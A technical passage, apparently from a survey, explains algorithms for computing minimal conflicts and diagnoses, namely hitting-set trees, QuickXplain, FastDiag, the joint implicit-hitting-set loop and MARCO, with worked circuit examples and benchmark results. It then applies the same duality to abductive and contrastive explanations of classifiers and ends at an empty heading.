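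Jannach and colleagues tested both versions on five circuits from a diagnosis competition, with 20 fault scenarios per circuit and 100 repetitions. On four threads, the level-wise search ran 1.28 to 2.00 times as fast as the sequential one, and the fully parallel search ran 1.78 to 3.44 times as fast. The level-wise search beat the fully parallel one only on the smallest circuit, where the sequential search took 78 milliseconds and coordinating the threads used up much of the gain. For the two largest circuits, they had to limit the depth of the tree to the actual number of faults because the sequential search would otherwise have taken too long.

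Work is also wasted between measurements. The usual practice is to discard the tree after each measurement and build a new one, although much of it will be the same. Reiter asked in 1987 whether the old tree could be reused. Rodler's *DynamicHS* (2020) is an algorithm that keeps the tree and adapts it to each measurement. On 20 faulty knowledge bases, it took less time than the HS-tree in 96% of the diagnostic sessions. The median time saving across test scenarios was 52%, and the largest was 75%. DynamicHS needs more memory because it stores the tree between measurements, but it never ran out of memory on a problem that the HS-tree could handle.

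Memory can also be the tighter limit. Breadth-first search, which extends the smallest set first, and best-first search, which extends the most probable set first, both store every unfinished path, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with depth. Rodler's RBF-HS finds diagnoses in best-first order while storing little more than the branch it is working on. It follows the most promising branch until a node elsewhere in the tree looks better. It then deletes the branch, keeping only the probability of its best node, and rebuilds it if that probability later becomes the highest available. For a fixed number of diagnoses, its memory use grows linearly with the number of components. The method assumes that each component is more likely to work than to fail, so that adding a component to a set always makes the set less probable.

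Rodler compared RBF-HS with the HS-tree on 12 faulty knowledge bases of 42 to 33,203 axioms, searching for the smallest diagnoses first. RBF-HS used up to 98% less memory and, despite having to rebuild branches, was at least as fast in 40% of the cases. One reason is that the HS-tree must keep a very long list of unfinished nodes sorted, which can take longer than rebuilding branches.

### Comparing the algorithms

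Some algorithms compute hitting sets without a tree. The General Diagnostic Engine (GDE) of de Kleer and Williams takes the conflicts one at a time and updates a list of hitting sets. It keeps each set that already hits the new conflict, replaces every other set with larger ones that each add one component of the conflict, and drops any that are not minimal. For the adder, the conflict {X1, X2} gives the hitting sets {X1} and {X2}. The conflict {X1, A2, O1} then leaves {X1} unchanged and replaces {X2} with {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}. The Boolean algorithm picks a component and splits the problem into two cases. In the first, the hitting set includes the component, so the algorithm removes every conflict containing it. In the second, the hitting set excludes the component, so the algorithm removes it from all the conflicts.

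Pill and colleagues implemented both methods in Python, along with HS-DAG, three other approaches, and HST, a tree variant that avoids generating some redundant nodes. Each program received a precomputed list of conflicts and had 300 seconds and 2 GiB of memory. Some of the lists were artificial, with either separate or random conflicts. The researchers produced the others by inserting faults into four benchmark circuits of 202 to 880 gates, with 100 samples per circuit.

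The Boolean algorithm and GDE were the fastest overall. In the circuit tests with single faults, only GDE and the recursive version of the Boolean algorithm found all hitting sets of up to three components in every sample within the limits. HS-DAG was competitive on some artificial lists, and both it and GDE were faster than the Boolean algorithm on lists of more than about 500 random conflicts. Two programs that passed the problem to a satisfiability (SAT) solver did badly, taking around 100 times as long as HS-DAG, HST and GDE to search for single-component hitting sets in the circuits. Inserting three faults instead of one made the circuit samples easier because it produced fewer conflicts. In the largest circuit, the average number of conflicts fell from 120.3 to 15.5.

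These times exclude the prover, which Reiter designed the tree to use sparingly. The Boolean algorithm needs all the conflicts at the start, whereas HS-DAG and HST can obtain conflicts as they go. Pill and colleagues call this the main advantage of HS-DAG and think it could be decisive for some applications. Their results are a good guide when the conflicts are already known, but they do not show which method would diagnose a circuit fastest from its description.

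SAT solvers have done better in later tests. Kabir and Meel (2025), in *A Simple and Effective ASP-Based Tool for Enumerating Minimal Hitting Sets*, gave six programs 1,000 seconds for each of 3,014 collections of sets. A SAT-based program listed all the minimal hitting sets for 1,735 collections, Hitman, an existing hitting-set tool, did so for 1,846, and their own tool, MinHit-ASP, did so for 1,948. MinHit-ASP turns each set into a logical rule that at least one member must be chosen, and a solver for such rules returns only minimal choices. A difference in the task may explain part of the change from the earlier results, since Pill and colleagues made their SAT programs find hitting sets in order of size, while Kabir and Meel ran Hitman without any such order. They did not test the HS-tree, and their programs also started from complete lists. For about a third of the collections, none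 of the six programs finished within the time limit.

A program that is fast on average can still be very slow on some inputs. MMCS, another program for listing minimal hitting sets, builds each set one element at a time and abandons it as soon as an element becomes redundant. *Minimal-to-Maximal Conversion Search Is Not Output-Polynomial* (2026) proves that the running time of MMCS can grow exponentially even on collections with relatively few minimal hitting sets. MMCS has two heuristics for keeping the search small, and each prevents this growth on some collections but not all.

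In *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations: A Unified Approach for C Software and Boolean Circuits*, Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025) compared their tool, CFaults, with hitting set dualisation, the best publicly available method for circuits. Both methods start from the faulty system itself. CFaults combines all the failed tests of a program or circuit into one optimisation problem. It was faster on C programs and located faults in 15% more of them, but on benchmark circuits it was generally slower and located faults in 6% fewer.

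## Finding single sets and enumerating both families together

An HS-tree is simplest to run when every conflict in it is minimal, but solvers often return assumptions that a contradiction doesn't need. Procedures that remove these assumptions find one minimal conflict or, with small changes, one minimal diagnosis. Hitting set dualisation, the method that Orvalho and colleagues compared with CFaults, uses such a procedure inside a loop that lists both minimal conflicts and minimal diagnoses.

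The circuit with three multipliers and two adders is small enough to follow by hand. Reiter calls its upper adder A1 and its lower adder A2; these are not the AND gates of the full adder. A1 outputs 10 instead of 12, and the minimal conflicts are {M1, M2, A1} and {M1, M3, A1, A2}.

### Deletion

The simplest procedure is *deletion*. It starts from any conflict, drops one component and calls the solver on the rest. If the rest is still a conflict, the component stays out; otherwise it goes back in. Deletion then does the same with the next component. Starting from all five components of the multiplier circuit, it makes these calls:

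| Component dropped | Components assumed normal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | M2, M3, A1, A2 | consistent, so M1 goes back |
| M2 | M1, M3, A1, A2 | conflict, so M2 stays out |
| M3 | M1, A1, A2 | consistent, so M3 goes back |
| A1 | M1, M3, A2 | consistent, so A1 goes back |
| A2 | M1, M3, A1 | consistent, so A2 goes back |

The result is the minimal conflict {M1, M3, A1, A2}. Each component needs only one test. For example, M1 was put back because the other four components could all be normal together. Any subset of those four could then be normal too, including {M3, A1, A2}, so M1 is still necessary in the final set.

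A conflict with n components takes n calls. Many solvers help avoid some of these calls by returning a *core*, the assumptions they used to derive the contradiction. Deletion can then discard everything outside the core at once.

The order in which deletion tests the components determines which minimal conflict it returns. In the reverse order, it removes A2, keeps A1, removes M3, and ends with {M1, M2, A1}. Deletion returns any given minimal conflict if it first tests all the components outside that conflict.

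To find a minimal diagnosis, the procedure instead starts with no assumptions and adds components one at a time to the set assumed normal, leaving out any that would create a contradiction. The components left out form a minimal diagnosis, and finding them again takes n calls. In the multiplier circuit, M1, M2 and M3 can be normal together. Adding A1 causes a contradiction, but adding A2 doesn't, so the diagnosis is {A1}.

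### QuickXplain and FastDiag

Deletion is wasteful when a large system has a small conflict, because it removes the irrelevant components one by one. QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, can remove half of them with a single call. Its central step takes a set B that is not a conflict and a set C such that B and C together are one. It returns a minimal part of C that makes a conflict when added to B:

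```
NEEDED(B, C)
    if C has only one component: return C
    split C into two halves, C1 and C2
    if B ∪ C1 is a conflict: return NEEDED(B, C1)
    X2 ← NEEDED(B ∪ C1, C2)
    if B ∪ X2 is a conflict: return X2
    X1 ← NEEDED(B ∪ X2, C1)
    return X1 ∪ X2
```

At the start, B is empty and C contains all the components. If the first half of C is a conflict, QuickXplain discards the second half. Otherwise it assumes the whole first half is normal and finds which components of the second half are necessary to complete a conflict. It then keeps only those and finds which components of the first half are necessary to complete a conflict with them.

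The combined result is minimal. Removing any component of X1 removes the contradiction because X1 is minimal given B and X2. Removing any component of X2 also removes it, because the rest of X2 is consistent with B and all of C1, which contains X1.

The number of calls depends on k, the size of the conflict that QuickXplain returns. A group splits only if it contains some member of that conflict, and each split leads to at most two calls. If the groups halve evenly, there are at most k − 1 such groups while the halving goes from one group to k groups. Below that, there are at most k of them at each of the remaining log₂(n/k) levels. This gives 2k·log₂(n/k) + 2k − 2 calls. Two more calls at the start, to confirm that the whole set is a conflict and the empty set is not, bring the total to the usual bound,

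2k·log₂(n/k) + 2k.

For a conflict of four components in a system of 1,024, the bound is 72 calls, whereas deletion from the full set needs 1,024. The advantage disappears when the conflict contains a large share of the components. If it contains half of them, the bound is twice the number of calls that deletion needs. In the multiplier circuit, QuickXplain makes seven calls to find {M1, M2, A1}, not counting the two at the start, while deletion makes five.

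In *A Diagnosis Algorithm for Inconsistent Constraint Sets*, Felfernig and Schubert apply the same idea to diagnoses. Their algorithm, FastDiag, is meant for settings such as online shops, where a customer who has asked for an impossible combination of features wants to know quickly what to give up. FastDiag finds a minimal diagnosis without computing any conflicts. A search based on conflicts has to find at least n minimal conflicts before it can return a minimal diagnosis with n elements, because each element must hit some conflict that no other element hits.

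Le, Vidal Silva and colleagues (2023), in *FASTDIAGP*, give the example of a customer who wants a smartwatch with a cellular connection, an analog screen and a compass, but without GPS. The manufacturer's rules do not allow a cellular connection with an analog screen, and a compass requires GPS. After confirming that the four wishes are inconsistent with the rules, FastDiag proceeds as follows:

1. It tests the first two wishes together. Cellular and analog are inconsistent, so it splits them.
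2. It tests cellular alone, which is possible, and keeps it. Analog has to go, and this takes no further call because the pair has just failed.
3. It tests the other two wishes together with cellular. A compass without GPS is impossible, so it splits them as well.
4. It tests cellular with a compass, which is possible, and keeps the compass. The wish for no GPS has to go, again without a further call.

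The minimal diagnosis consists of the analog screen and the absence of GPS. FastDiag found it in five calls, including the first. If the customer lists the wishes from most to least important, the result keeps each wish compatible with the more important ones it keeps. Adding wishes one at a time in that order would give the same diagnosis, so the halving changes only the number of calls.

The argument for QuickXplain's bound also works for FastDiag. FastDiag splits a group of wishes only if the group contains a member of the diagnosis, so finding a diagnosis with d elements takes at most 2d·log₂(n/d) + 2d calls when each split is even.

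FastDiag can also find further diagnoses. In Felfernig and Schubert's example, a customer asks for an estate car, fuel consumption of four litres per 100 kilometres, and four-wheel drive, any two of which are incompatible. The first diagnosis is to give up the estate car and the low consumption. To find another, the program fixes one member of that diagnosis, so that it can't be given up, and runs again. If the estate car is fixed, the customer must give up the other two wishes. Repeating this produces a tree like Reiter's, but with diagnoses as labels. Along each branch, the program fixes one member of every diagnosis it finds, until the fixed wishes hit all the diagnoses. By the duality, those wishes form a conflict. For example, fixing both the estate car and the low consumption leaves no diagnosis, because the two are incompatible.

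Le and colleagues speed up a single run of FastDiag by using several processor cores. Each consistency check depends on the result of the one before, so their program starts the possible next checks before the current one finishes. While it tests {c1, c2}, for instance, it also tests {c1}, in case the pair is inconsistent, and {c1, c2, c3}, in case the pair is consistent. On an inconsistent set of configuration rules for the Linux kernel, the running time fell as they added cores.

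Extracting several conflicts in one run also saves work. *MERGEXPLAIN* (Shchekotykhin, Jannach and Schmitz, 2015) divides the problem into smaller independent parts and searches each for conflicts. This approach suits the smartwatch because one conflict lies entirely in the first half of the list and the other in the second.

### The joint loop

None of these procedures is a good way to list every minimal set by repetition. Deletion on the multiplier circuit can follow 120 different orders, all of which lead to one of two conflicts, and nothing in the results shows that there isn't a third. The joint loop avoids both repetition and doubt by using the sets it has found to choose the next one to test. Here K is the collection of conflicts found so far, and D is the collection of diagnoses:

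```
K and D start empty
repeat
    H ← a minimal hitting set of K that contains no member of D
    if there is no such H: stop
    if the components outside H can all be normal:
        report H as a minimal diagnosis and add it to D
    otherwise:
        U ← the components outside H, shrunk to a minimal conflict
        report U as a minimal conflict and add it to K
```

Deletion or QuickXplain can do the shrinking. A separate solver usually looks for H, with the constraints that H must include at least one component of each conflict in K and leave out at least one component of each diagnosis in D. Researchers call the hitting sets *implicit* because the solver has no constraints for conflicts that haven't been discovered yet.

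Every H that the loop reports is a minimal diagnosis. H is a diagnosis because the components outside it can all be normal. If a proper subset of H were also a diagnosis, it would hit every conflict, including those in K, so H would not be a minimal hitting set of K. The loop therefore never has to shrink a diagnosis.

Every U is a new conflict, because it shares no element with H, while H hits every set in K. Every H is also new, because it contains no earlier diagnosis. Each round therefore adds a new set to one of two finite families, so the loop must stop.

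When the loop stops, D contains every minimal diagnosis. Any minimal diagnosis hits all the conflicts in K, so it contains a minimal hitting set of K. That hitting set must contain a member of D, because otherwise the loop would have continued. The diagnosis therefore contains a member of D, and since both are minimal diagnoses, they are the same set.

The list of conflicts is also complete, for the same reason as in a finished HS-tree. A full run therefore takes one round for each minimal conflict, one for each minimal diagnosis, and a last round that finds no H.

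For the multiplier circuit, suppose that the loop shrinks conflicts by deletion in the reverse order, from A2 to M1.

| Round | H | Components assumed normal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | M1, M2, M3, A1, A2 | inconsistent; conflict {M1, M2, A1} |
| 2 | {M1} | M2, M3, A1, A2 | consistent; diagnosis {M1} |
| 3 | {M2} | M1, M3, A1, A2 | inconsistent; conflict {M1, M3, A1, A2} |
| 4 | {A1} | M1, M2, M3, A2 | consistent; diagnosis {A1} |
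| 5 | {M2, M3} | M1, A1, A2 | consistent; diagnosis {M2, M3} |
| 6 | {M2, A2} | M1, M3, A1 | consistent; diagnosis {M2, A2} |
| 7 | none | no call | stop |

After round 1, the single conflict has three minimal hitting sets, {M1}, {M2} and {A1}. {M2} fails its test in round 3, and the resulting conflict leads to the two double faults. In {M2, M3}, M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8 to make up the difference. In {M2, A2}, M2 again outputs 4, and A2, the lower adder, adds 4 and 6 to get 12.

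The six tests in the table, plus five calls to shrink the first conflict and four to shrink the second, make 15 calls, about half of the 32 needed to test every set.

Ignatiev and colleagues add an optional check after each diagnosis that ends the run if no other diagnoses remain. The run can end before all the minimal conflicts have been found, so the check saves time for a user who wants only diagnoses. To get all the minimal conflicts too, the user has to let the loop continue or compute them as the minimal hitting sets of the diagnoses. Ignatiev and colleagues also note that the loop could produce exponentially many conflicts between one diagnosis and the next.

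### Which sets come first

The best-known enumeration methods use the same duality but produce the sets in different orders, which matters if the user expects to stop before the end.

James Bailey and Peter Stuckey's 2005 method is the joint loop with the two families exchanged. It adds constraints to a consistent set until no more can be added without making it inconsistent, and the constraints left out form an MCS. It then tests the minimal hitting sets of the MCSes found so far for consistency. Any that is inconsistent is an MUS, by a proof that mirrors the one for diagnoses. If one is consistent, the method extends it in the same way to find the next MCS.

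This method cannot find a conflict with three components until it has found at least three diagnoses, because a minimal hitting set of that size needs at least three sets to hit. On the multiplier circuit, it therefore finds at least three of the four diagnoses before its first conflict.

CAMUS, which Mark Liffiton and Karem Sakallah described in 2008, finds the two families in separate phases. The first phase lists all the MCSes in order of size by allowing one constraint to fail, then two, and so on, while excluding supersets of those already found. The second computes the MUSes as the minimal hitting sets of the complete list, without calling the solver again. On the multiplier circuit, the first phase would find {M1} and {A1}, then {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}, and the second would compute the two conflicts from these four sets. The smallest diagnoses come early, but a user who runs out of time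 in the first phase gets no conflicts.

MARCO, by Liffiton, Alessandro Previti and colleagues (2016), produces sets of both kinds throughout the run. It keeps a *map*, a logical formula whose solutions are the subsets it has not yet classified as consistent or inconsistent. MARCO takes a subset from the map and tests it. If the subset is inconsistent, MARCO shrinks it to an MUS and removes all supersets of the MUS from the map, since they must also be inconsistent. If the subset is consistent, MARCO enlarges it as far as consistency allows and removes all subsets of the result, since they must also be consistent. The elements outside the enlarged set form an MCS.

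For the multiplier circuit, the map starts with all 32 sets of components that one could assume to be normal. The conflict {M1, M2, A1} removes four of them. The diagnosis {M1} then removes the 16 sets without M1. The other results, taken in the order of the table above, remove one, eight, two and one, leaving none.

MARCO and the joint loop are the same if MARCO always takes a maximal set from the map, meaning one that it cannot extend without leaving the unexplored region. An unexplored set contains no known conflict, so the components outside it hit every known conflict. It also isn't contained in any set already shown to be consistent, so the components outside it contain no known diagnosis. When the unexplored set is maximal, the set of components outside it is minimal, and this is the H of the joint loop. A consistent set chosen this way needs no enlarging. If MARCO starts from smaller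 sets, it has to enlarge the consistent ones but may have less to remove from the inconsistent ones.

### Minimum diagnoses

The loop as given may choose any minimal hitting set, so it could report {M2, M3} before {A1}. If the solver that looks for H always returns the smallest available hitting set, the first diagnosis is minimum. Every diagnosis hits all the conflicts in K, and no set smaller than H does, so no diagnosis is smaller than H. The loop then reports the remaining diagnoses in order of increasing size, because adding conflicts and excluding old diagnoses never makes the smallest available hitting set smaller.

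In this version, even a failed test gives a lower bound on the number of faulty components. If no diagnosis has appeared yet and the smallest hitting set has three components, at least three components must be faulty. The bound holds even if the conflicts in K are not minimal. Shrinking them is still useful, since a smaller conflict excludes more sets and usually raises the bound sooner.

Size is a sensible criterion if all faults are about equally likely. If faults are independent but have different probabilities, the solver can minimise total weight instead. A component that fails with probability p gets the weight log((1 − p)/p), which is positive when p is below 1/2. The hitting set with the smallest total weight is then the most probable, and by the same argument, the first diagnosis found is the most probable one.

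However, every round of the loop has to find a smallest hitting set, which is a hard optimisation problem. Ignatiev and colleagues use a MAX-SAT solver for this step and an ordinary SAT solver for the consistency tests.

### Several observations

A programmer may have hundreds of failed tests of the same program, each of which is an observation. A set of components is a diagnosis for all the observations if, for each one separately, the components outside the set can all be normal. The logical encoding gives each observation its own copy of the system description, because the same wire may carry different values in different tests. The copies share the statements about which components are abnormal.

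With several observations, only the loop's test changes: it checks H against the observations one at a time. If some observation is inconsistent with the components outside H being normal, the loop shrinks those components to a conflict for that observation and looks for a new H. It reports H as a diagnosis only if H passes for every observation. The proof that each reported H is a minimal diagnosis stays the same, since a diagnosis for all the observations has to hit the conflicts from each of them. However, a reported conflict is guaranteed to be minimal only for the observation that produced it, since another observation may have a smaller conflict inside it.

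The six-gate benchmark circuit described earlier, in which one gate is stuck at 0, has gates z1 to z4, o1 and o2. Its three observations taken separately have these minimal diagnoses:

| Observation | Minimal diagnoses |
|---|---|
| 1 | {z2}, {z3}, {z1, z4}, {z1, o2}, {z4, o1}, {o1, o2} |
| 2 | {z2}, {z3}, {z4}, {o2} |
| 3 | {z2}, {z4}, {o2}, {z3, o1} |

The union of one diagnosis for each observation is always a diagnosis for all three, but there are 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 ways to choose them, and many of the results are redundant. For example, combining {z2}, {z3} and {z4} gives {z2, z3, z4}, although {z2} is enough. Only eight of the possible sets are minimal: {z2}, {z1, z4}, {z1, o2}, {z3, z4}, {z3, o1}, {z3, o2}, {z4, o1} and {o1, o2}.

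The conflicts are much more compact. The minimal hitting sets of each row are its conflicts, and there are only three different ones across all rows: {z2, z3, z4, o2}, {z2, z4, o1, o2} and {z1, z2, z3, o1}. The first belongs to all three observations, so the loop needs to find it only once. The minimal hitting sets of these three conflicts are the eight diagnoses.

Analysing observations separately can become infeasible even when the answer is simple. Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2017), in *Model Based Diagnosis of Multiple Observations with Implicit Hitting Sets*, imagine a program of if-then rules that advises people on holiday. For a guest at a luxury resort, four rules lead from being on holiday to kite surfing and then to getting some sleep. Four others lead to wind surfing and then to getting some rest. Under the two final rules, both wrong, a guest who sleeps should call off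 the holiday and a guest who rests should see a doctor.

To prevent both conclusions, the programmer must reject one of the five rules that lead to each. This gives 5 × 5 = 25 minimal diagnoses, only one of which consists of the two wrong rules. With k activities, half leading to each conclusion, the number is more than 4^k. For 20 activities, it exceeds a trillion.

In a test that starts from a late night, two rules that the programmer trusts lead straight to rest and sleep, so each wrong rule is a conflict by itself. This leaves the pair of wrong rules as the only diagnosis for all the tests. The joint loop finds at most one conflict for each activity plus these two, or 22 for 20 activities, before it reports that diagnosis. An analysis that begins by listing every diagnosis for one of the holiday tests would never reach it.

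Ignatiev and colleagues compared the loop with DiagCombine, an existing method that lists the diagnoses for each observation and then combines them. They used 144 faulty versions of standard benchmark circuits, each with one stuck gate and 100 observations, and allowed 30 minutes per circuit. The loop solved all 144. DiagCombine solved 110, and their improved version of it, which avoids many redundant combinations, solved 128. The loop was also 100 to 10,000 times as fast. Some circuits had over 100,000 diagnoses for individual observations but no more than 100 for all the observations together.

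The choice of circuits favoured the loop somewhat. Ignatiev and colleagues kept only circuits with at most 100 minimal diagnoses for all observations combined, because they wanted to study cases in which many observations narrow down the fault. They do not claim that the loop would do best everywhere, and it could still fail on a system with exponentially many conflicts.

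## Sufficient feature sets and minimal changes in a classifier

Diagnosing a classifier starts from an *instance*, which is an input and the class the classifier predicts for it. As in the earlier loan example, features that keep their values correspond to components that work normally, and the requirement that the class be different corresponds to the observation.

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, writes the translation in Reiter's terms. Let vᵢ be the value of feature i in the instance, c the predicted class, and κ(x) the class that the classifier gives to an input x. The system description contains the sentence

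xᵢ = vᵢ or AB(i)

for each feature i, and the observation is κ(x) ≠ c. An abnormal feature may take any value, including its original one, so there are no fault models to worry about. Marques-Silva admits that the translation is somewhat artificial. In the adder, someone read the wrong digits off a real circuit, whereas here the classifier really did predict c and the "observation" is only a supposition.

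### Definitions and theorem

An *abductive explanation* (AXp) is a minimal set of features which, held at their values in the instance, guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. A *contrastive explanation* (CXp) is a minimal set of features which, when freed to take other values, allows the prediction to change. Sets that meet these conditions without having to be minimal are *weak* AXps and *weak* CXps. If F is the feature space, which contains every combination of feature values, the conditions are:

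- X is a weak AXp if ∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = c.
- Y is a weak CXp if ∃x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c.

The first condition means that no input can keep the values of the features in X and get a different class, so a weak AXp is a conflict and an AXp is a minimal conflict. The second means that some input keeps the value of every feature outside Y and gets a different class, so a weak CXp is a diagnosis and a CXp is a minimal diagnosis. Some researchers call AXps "prime implicant explanations" or "sufficient reasons", and CXps "necessary reasons".

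Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the AXps of an instance are the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. This follows from the general result for monotone properties. Being a weak AXp is monotone, because holding more features fixed leaves fewer inputs that could get a different class. Negating the first condition for the features outside Y gives the second condition for Y, so Y is a weak CXp exactly when its complement is not a weak AXp. The 2020 paper instead proves the duality by identifying AXps with MUSes and CXps with MCSes, then citing Reiter.

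The theorem holds regardless of how the classifier computes its answer, whether with a short list of rules or a neural network, provided that each input gets exactly one class.

### The wolf classifier

Suppose a classifier looks at three yes-or-no features of a picture: whether the animal has a snout, whether it has fur, and whether there is snow in the background. It predicts "wolf" if

(snout and fur) or snow.

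The instance is a picture with all three features, and the classifier labels it "wolf". The table lists every way to divide the features into those that keep their values and those that are free to vary.

| Features held | Features freed | Input with a different class |
|---|---|---|
| none | snout, fur, snow | a picture with none of the three |
| snout | fur, snow | snout only |
| fur | snout, snow | fur only |
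| snow | snout, fur | none exists |
| snout, fur | snow | none exists |
| snout, snow | fur | none exists |
| fur, snow | snout | none exists |
| snout, fur, snow | none | none exists |

In the last five rows, the held features guarantee "wolf", so those sets of held features are the weak AXps. The AXps are the minimal ones, {snow} and {snout, fur}. In the first three rows, the freed features allow a different class, so those sets of freed features are the weak CXps. The CXps are the minimal ones, {snout, snow} and {fur, snow}.

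The AXps and CXps are each other's minimal hitting sets. A set that hits both AXps, {snow} and {snout, fur}, must contain snow and either snout or fur, which gives the two CXps. A set that hits both CXps, {snout, snow} and {fur, snow}, must contain either snow or both snout and fur, which gives the two AXps.

Explanations are specific to an instance, so they can differ between pictures. This classifier predicts "not wolf" for a picture with a snout but no fur or snow. The only AXp is {fur, snow}, since the absence of both rules out "wolf" whether or not there is a snout. The CXps are {fur} and {snow}, because adding either one changes the prediction.

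Even a few CXps restrict what the AXps can be. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) notes, in its treatment of neural networks, that every AXp contains each feature that forms a CXp by itself and at least one feature from each two-feature CXp. For the picture with only a snout, the two single-feature CXps are fur and snow, so every AXp contains both.

### Putting the question to a solver

To test a set of features, one gives a solver two kinds of constraint: the features in the set keep their values, and the classifier predicts something other than c. If the constraints are inconsistent, the set is a weak AXp. If they are consistent, the remaining features are a weak CXp, and the solver's solution is an input with a different predicted class. Deletion, QuickXplain and the joint loop then work as they do for circuits. The way to express "predicts something other than c" depends on the classifier.

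A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each path ends in a class, so its CXps can be found without a general solver. For each path that ends in a different class, the features whose values in the instance disagree with the path form a set. Freeing these features is enough to follow the path, and any input that follows it must differ from the instance on all of them. The minimal sets are therefore the CXps. For example, a tree for the wolf classifier might test snow first, then the snout if there is no snow, and then fur if there is a snout. Two paths lead to "not wolf". One requires no snow and no snout, and the other requires no snow, a snout and no fur. The picture with all three features disagrees with the first path on {snout, snow} and with the second on {fur, snow}, so these are its CXps.

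The path an instance follows through a decision tree can be a poor explanation of its class. Marques-Silva gives the example of a tree trained on tic-tac-toe positions. The path for one position tests five squares, but the only AXp contains two of them, so the prediction stays the same whatever the other three contain.

A *decision list* consists of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies determines the class. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) proves that finding even one AXp for a decision list is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all lists. A rule applies only if every earlier rule fails, and these conditions can combine into a difficult satisfiability problem. The solution is to give this problem to a SAT solver, encoding the condition that some rule for another class applies and no earlier rule for c does.

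Boosted trees, such as those produced by the XGBoost library, add up scores from many small trees and predict the class with the highest total. In their 2020 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues encoded which leaf each tree reaches, summed the scores using real arithmetic, and used a solver to check whether another class could win. A later method uses a MAX-SAT solver. The thresholds in the trees divide each numerical feature into finitely many intervals, and the solver looks for the combination of intervals that gives a rival class its largest possible lead over the predicted class c. If that lead is not positive, the held features guarantee the prediction.

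Neural networks with ReLU units also have an exact encoding. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Linear equations and inequalities can therefore describe the network, with one yes-or-no variable per unit to record which case applies. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which industrial solvers exist. Programs for verifying neural networks can also be used to check whether changing only the features in the set can produce a different class.

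According to the 2020 paper, a logarithmic number of solver calls is enough to find one CXp, while known methods for finding one AXp need a number proportional to the number of features in the worst case. The search for a CXp can be a binary search. The program checks whether changing at most half the features can alter the class, then narrows the limit until it finds the smallest number that works. With 1,024 features, this takes about ten calls, although each is harder than an ordinary consistency check because the solver must also choose which features to change.

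### What a CXp leaves open

A CXp is a set of features, whereas a *counterfactual input* is a complete input that gets a different class. The definition of a CXp requires only one such input, called a *witness*. In the wolf example, {snout, snow} is a CXp because a picture with only fur is not classified as a wolf. If the fur stays, the other three combinations of snout and snow are still classified as wolves, including a snout without snow.

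A decision list from Ignatiev and Marques-Silva has the same structure, but its features take the values 0, 1 and 2. It predicts "minus" if features 1 and 2 both equal 1; otherwise "plus" if feature 3 is not 1; otherwise "minus". For the instance where every feature equals 1, the AXps are {1, 2} and {3}, and the CXps are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Freeing features 1 and 3 allows nine combinations of values, four of which change the class. The CXp gives the features to change but not the values to choose for them.

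The size of the smallest CXp is the smallest number of features that must be altered to change the classifier's answer. Any witness for a CXp must alter every feature in it, since otherwise a smaller set would have been enough. Conversely, the features altered by any class-changing input form a weak CXp. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses this link to connect CXps with adversarial examples, which are inputs modified to make a classifier change its answer.

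### Guaranteeing the change

A loan applicant might want to know more than that some combination of changes would work. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define a stronger kind of explanation, the *conjunctive counterfactual explanation* (CFXp). It has three parts:

- a minimal set G of features to change;
- a witness y, which differs from the instance only on G and gives the new values;
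- a *support* S, a set of other features that must keep their values in the instance.

Every input that takes y's values on G and the instance's values on S must get a different class from the instance, whatever values its other features take. The definition combines the "there is" of a CXp with the "for all" of an AXp.

The paper's running example uses the same rule as the wolf classifier. For the picture with only a snout, adding fur changes the prediction to "wolf" whether or not there is snow, as long as the snout stays. Here G is {fur} and S is {snout}. Adding snow changes the prediction regardless of the other two features, so when G is {snow}, S is empty.

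The sets of features to change are the same as the CXps. For any CXp, one can choose a witness and put every feature outside the CXp in the support, so that the witness is the only input covered. The guarantee therefore never requires changing more features than those in the CXp. The features in the support must stay fixed, so the practical aim is to keep the support small.

To find a smaller support, one computes a CXp and a witness y, then an AXp for y that contains the CXp. The support is the set of features in this AXp that are not in the CXp. Such an AXp always exists, and one can construct it by holding all features at y's values and releasing features outside the CXp for as long as y's class remains guaranteed. If a proper subset A of the features still held also guaranteed that class, A would have to lack a member of the CXp, because no more features outside the CXp can be released.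 The input with y's values on A and the instance's values elsewhere would then get y's class while differing from the instance on only part of the CXp, which contradicts the CXp's minimality.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features. The classifiers were boosted trees and small neural networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. The method finished in every case, taking a median of 0.5 seconds for the trees (mean 2.1) and 0.08 seconds for the networks (mean 0.31). For both, the median number of features to change was one and the mean was about two.

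The guarantees were much broader for the trees than for the networks. On average, 58.3% of the features were free in a tree explanation, compared with 17.4% in a network explanation. For 21.8% of the network predictions, no feature was free, so the guarantee covered only the witness. Choosing a witness that the network classified more decisively reduced this share to 11.8% and raised the average share of free features to 22.2%. Still, the results suggest that a change with a wide guarantee may be hard to find for a network, even one as small as these, which had at most 1,121 trainable parameters.

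The experiments also included a more demanding kind of explanation, based on the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's account of "if … were" statements. It requires finding all the closest inputs with a different class, meaning those that differ from the instance in the fewest features. The picture with only a snout has two, one with fur added and one with snow added. The boosted trees often had far more. The search reached its 300-second limit for 428 predictions, and where it finished, it found up to 17,697 closest inputs.

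Ignatiev and colleagues then compared CFXps with three established methods that return a single counterfactual input. The CFXp changed no more features than the other method in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the method and the type of classifier. The researchers point out that this isn't a general ranking. One of the methods minimises the size of the changes instead of their number, and another, DiCE, was faster on the trees. But when they computed an AXp for each input that DiCE returned, it left out at least one of the changed features in 22.6% of the tree cases and 9.2% of the network cases, so those changes weren't needed to guarantee the prediction.

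### Why the target class matters

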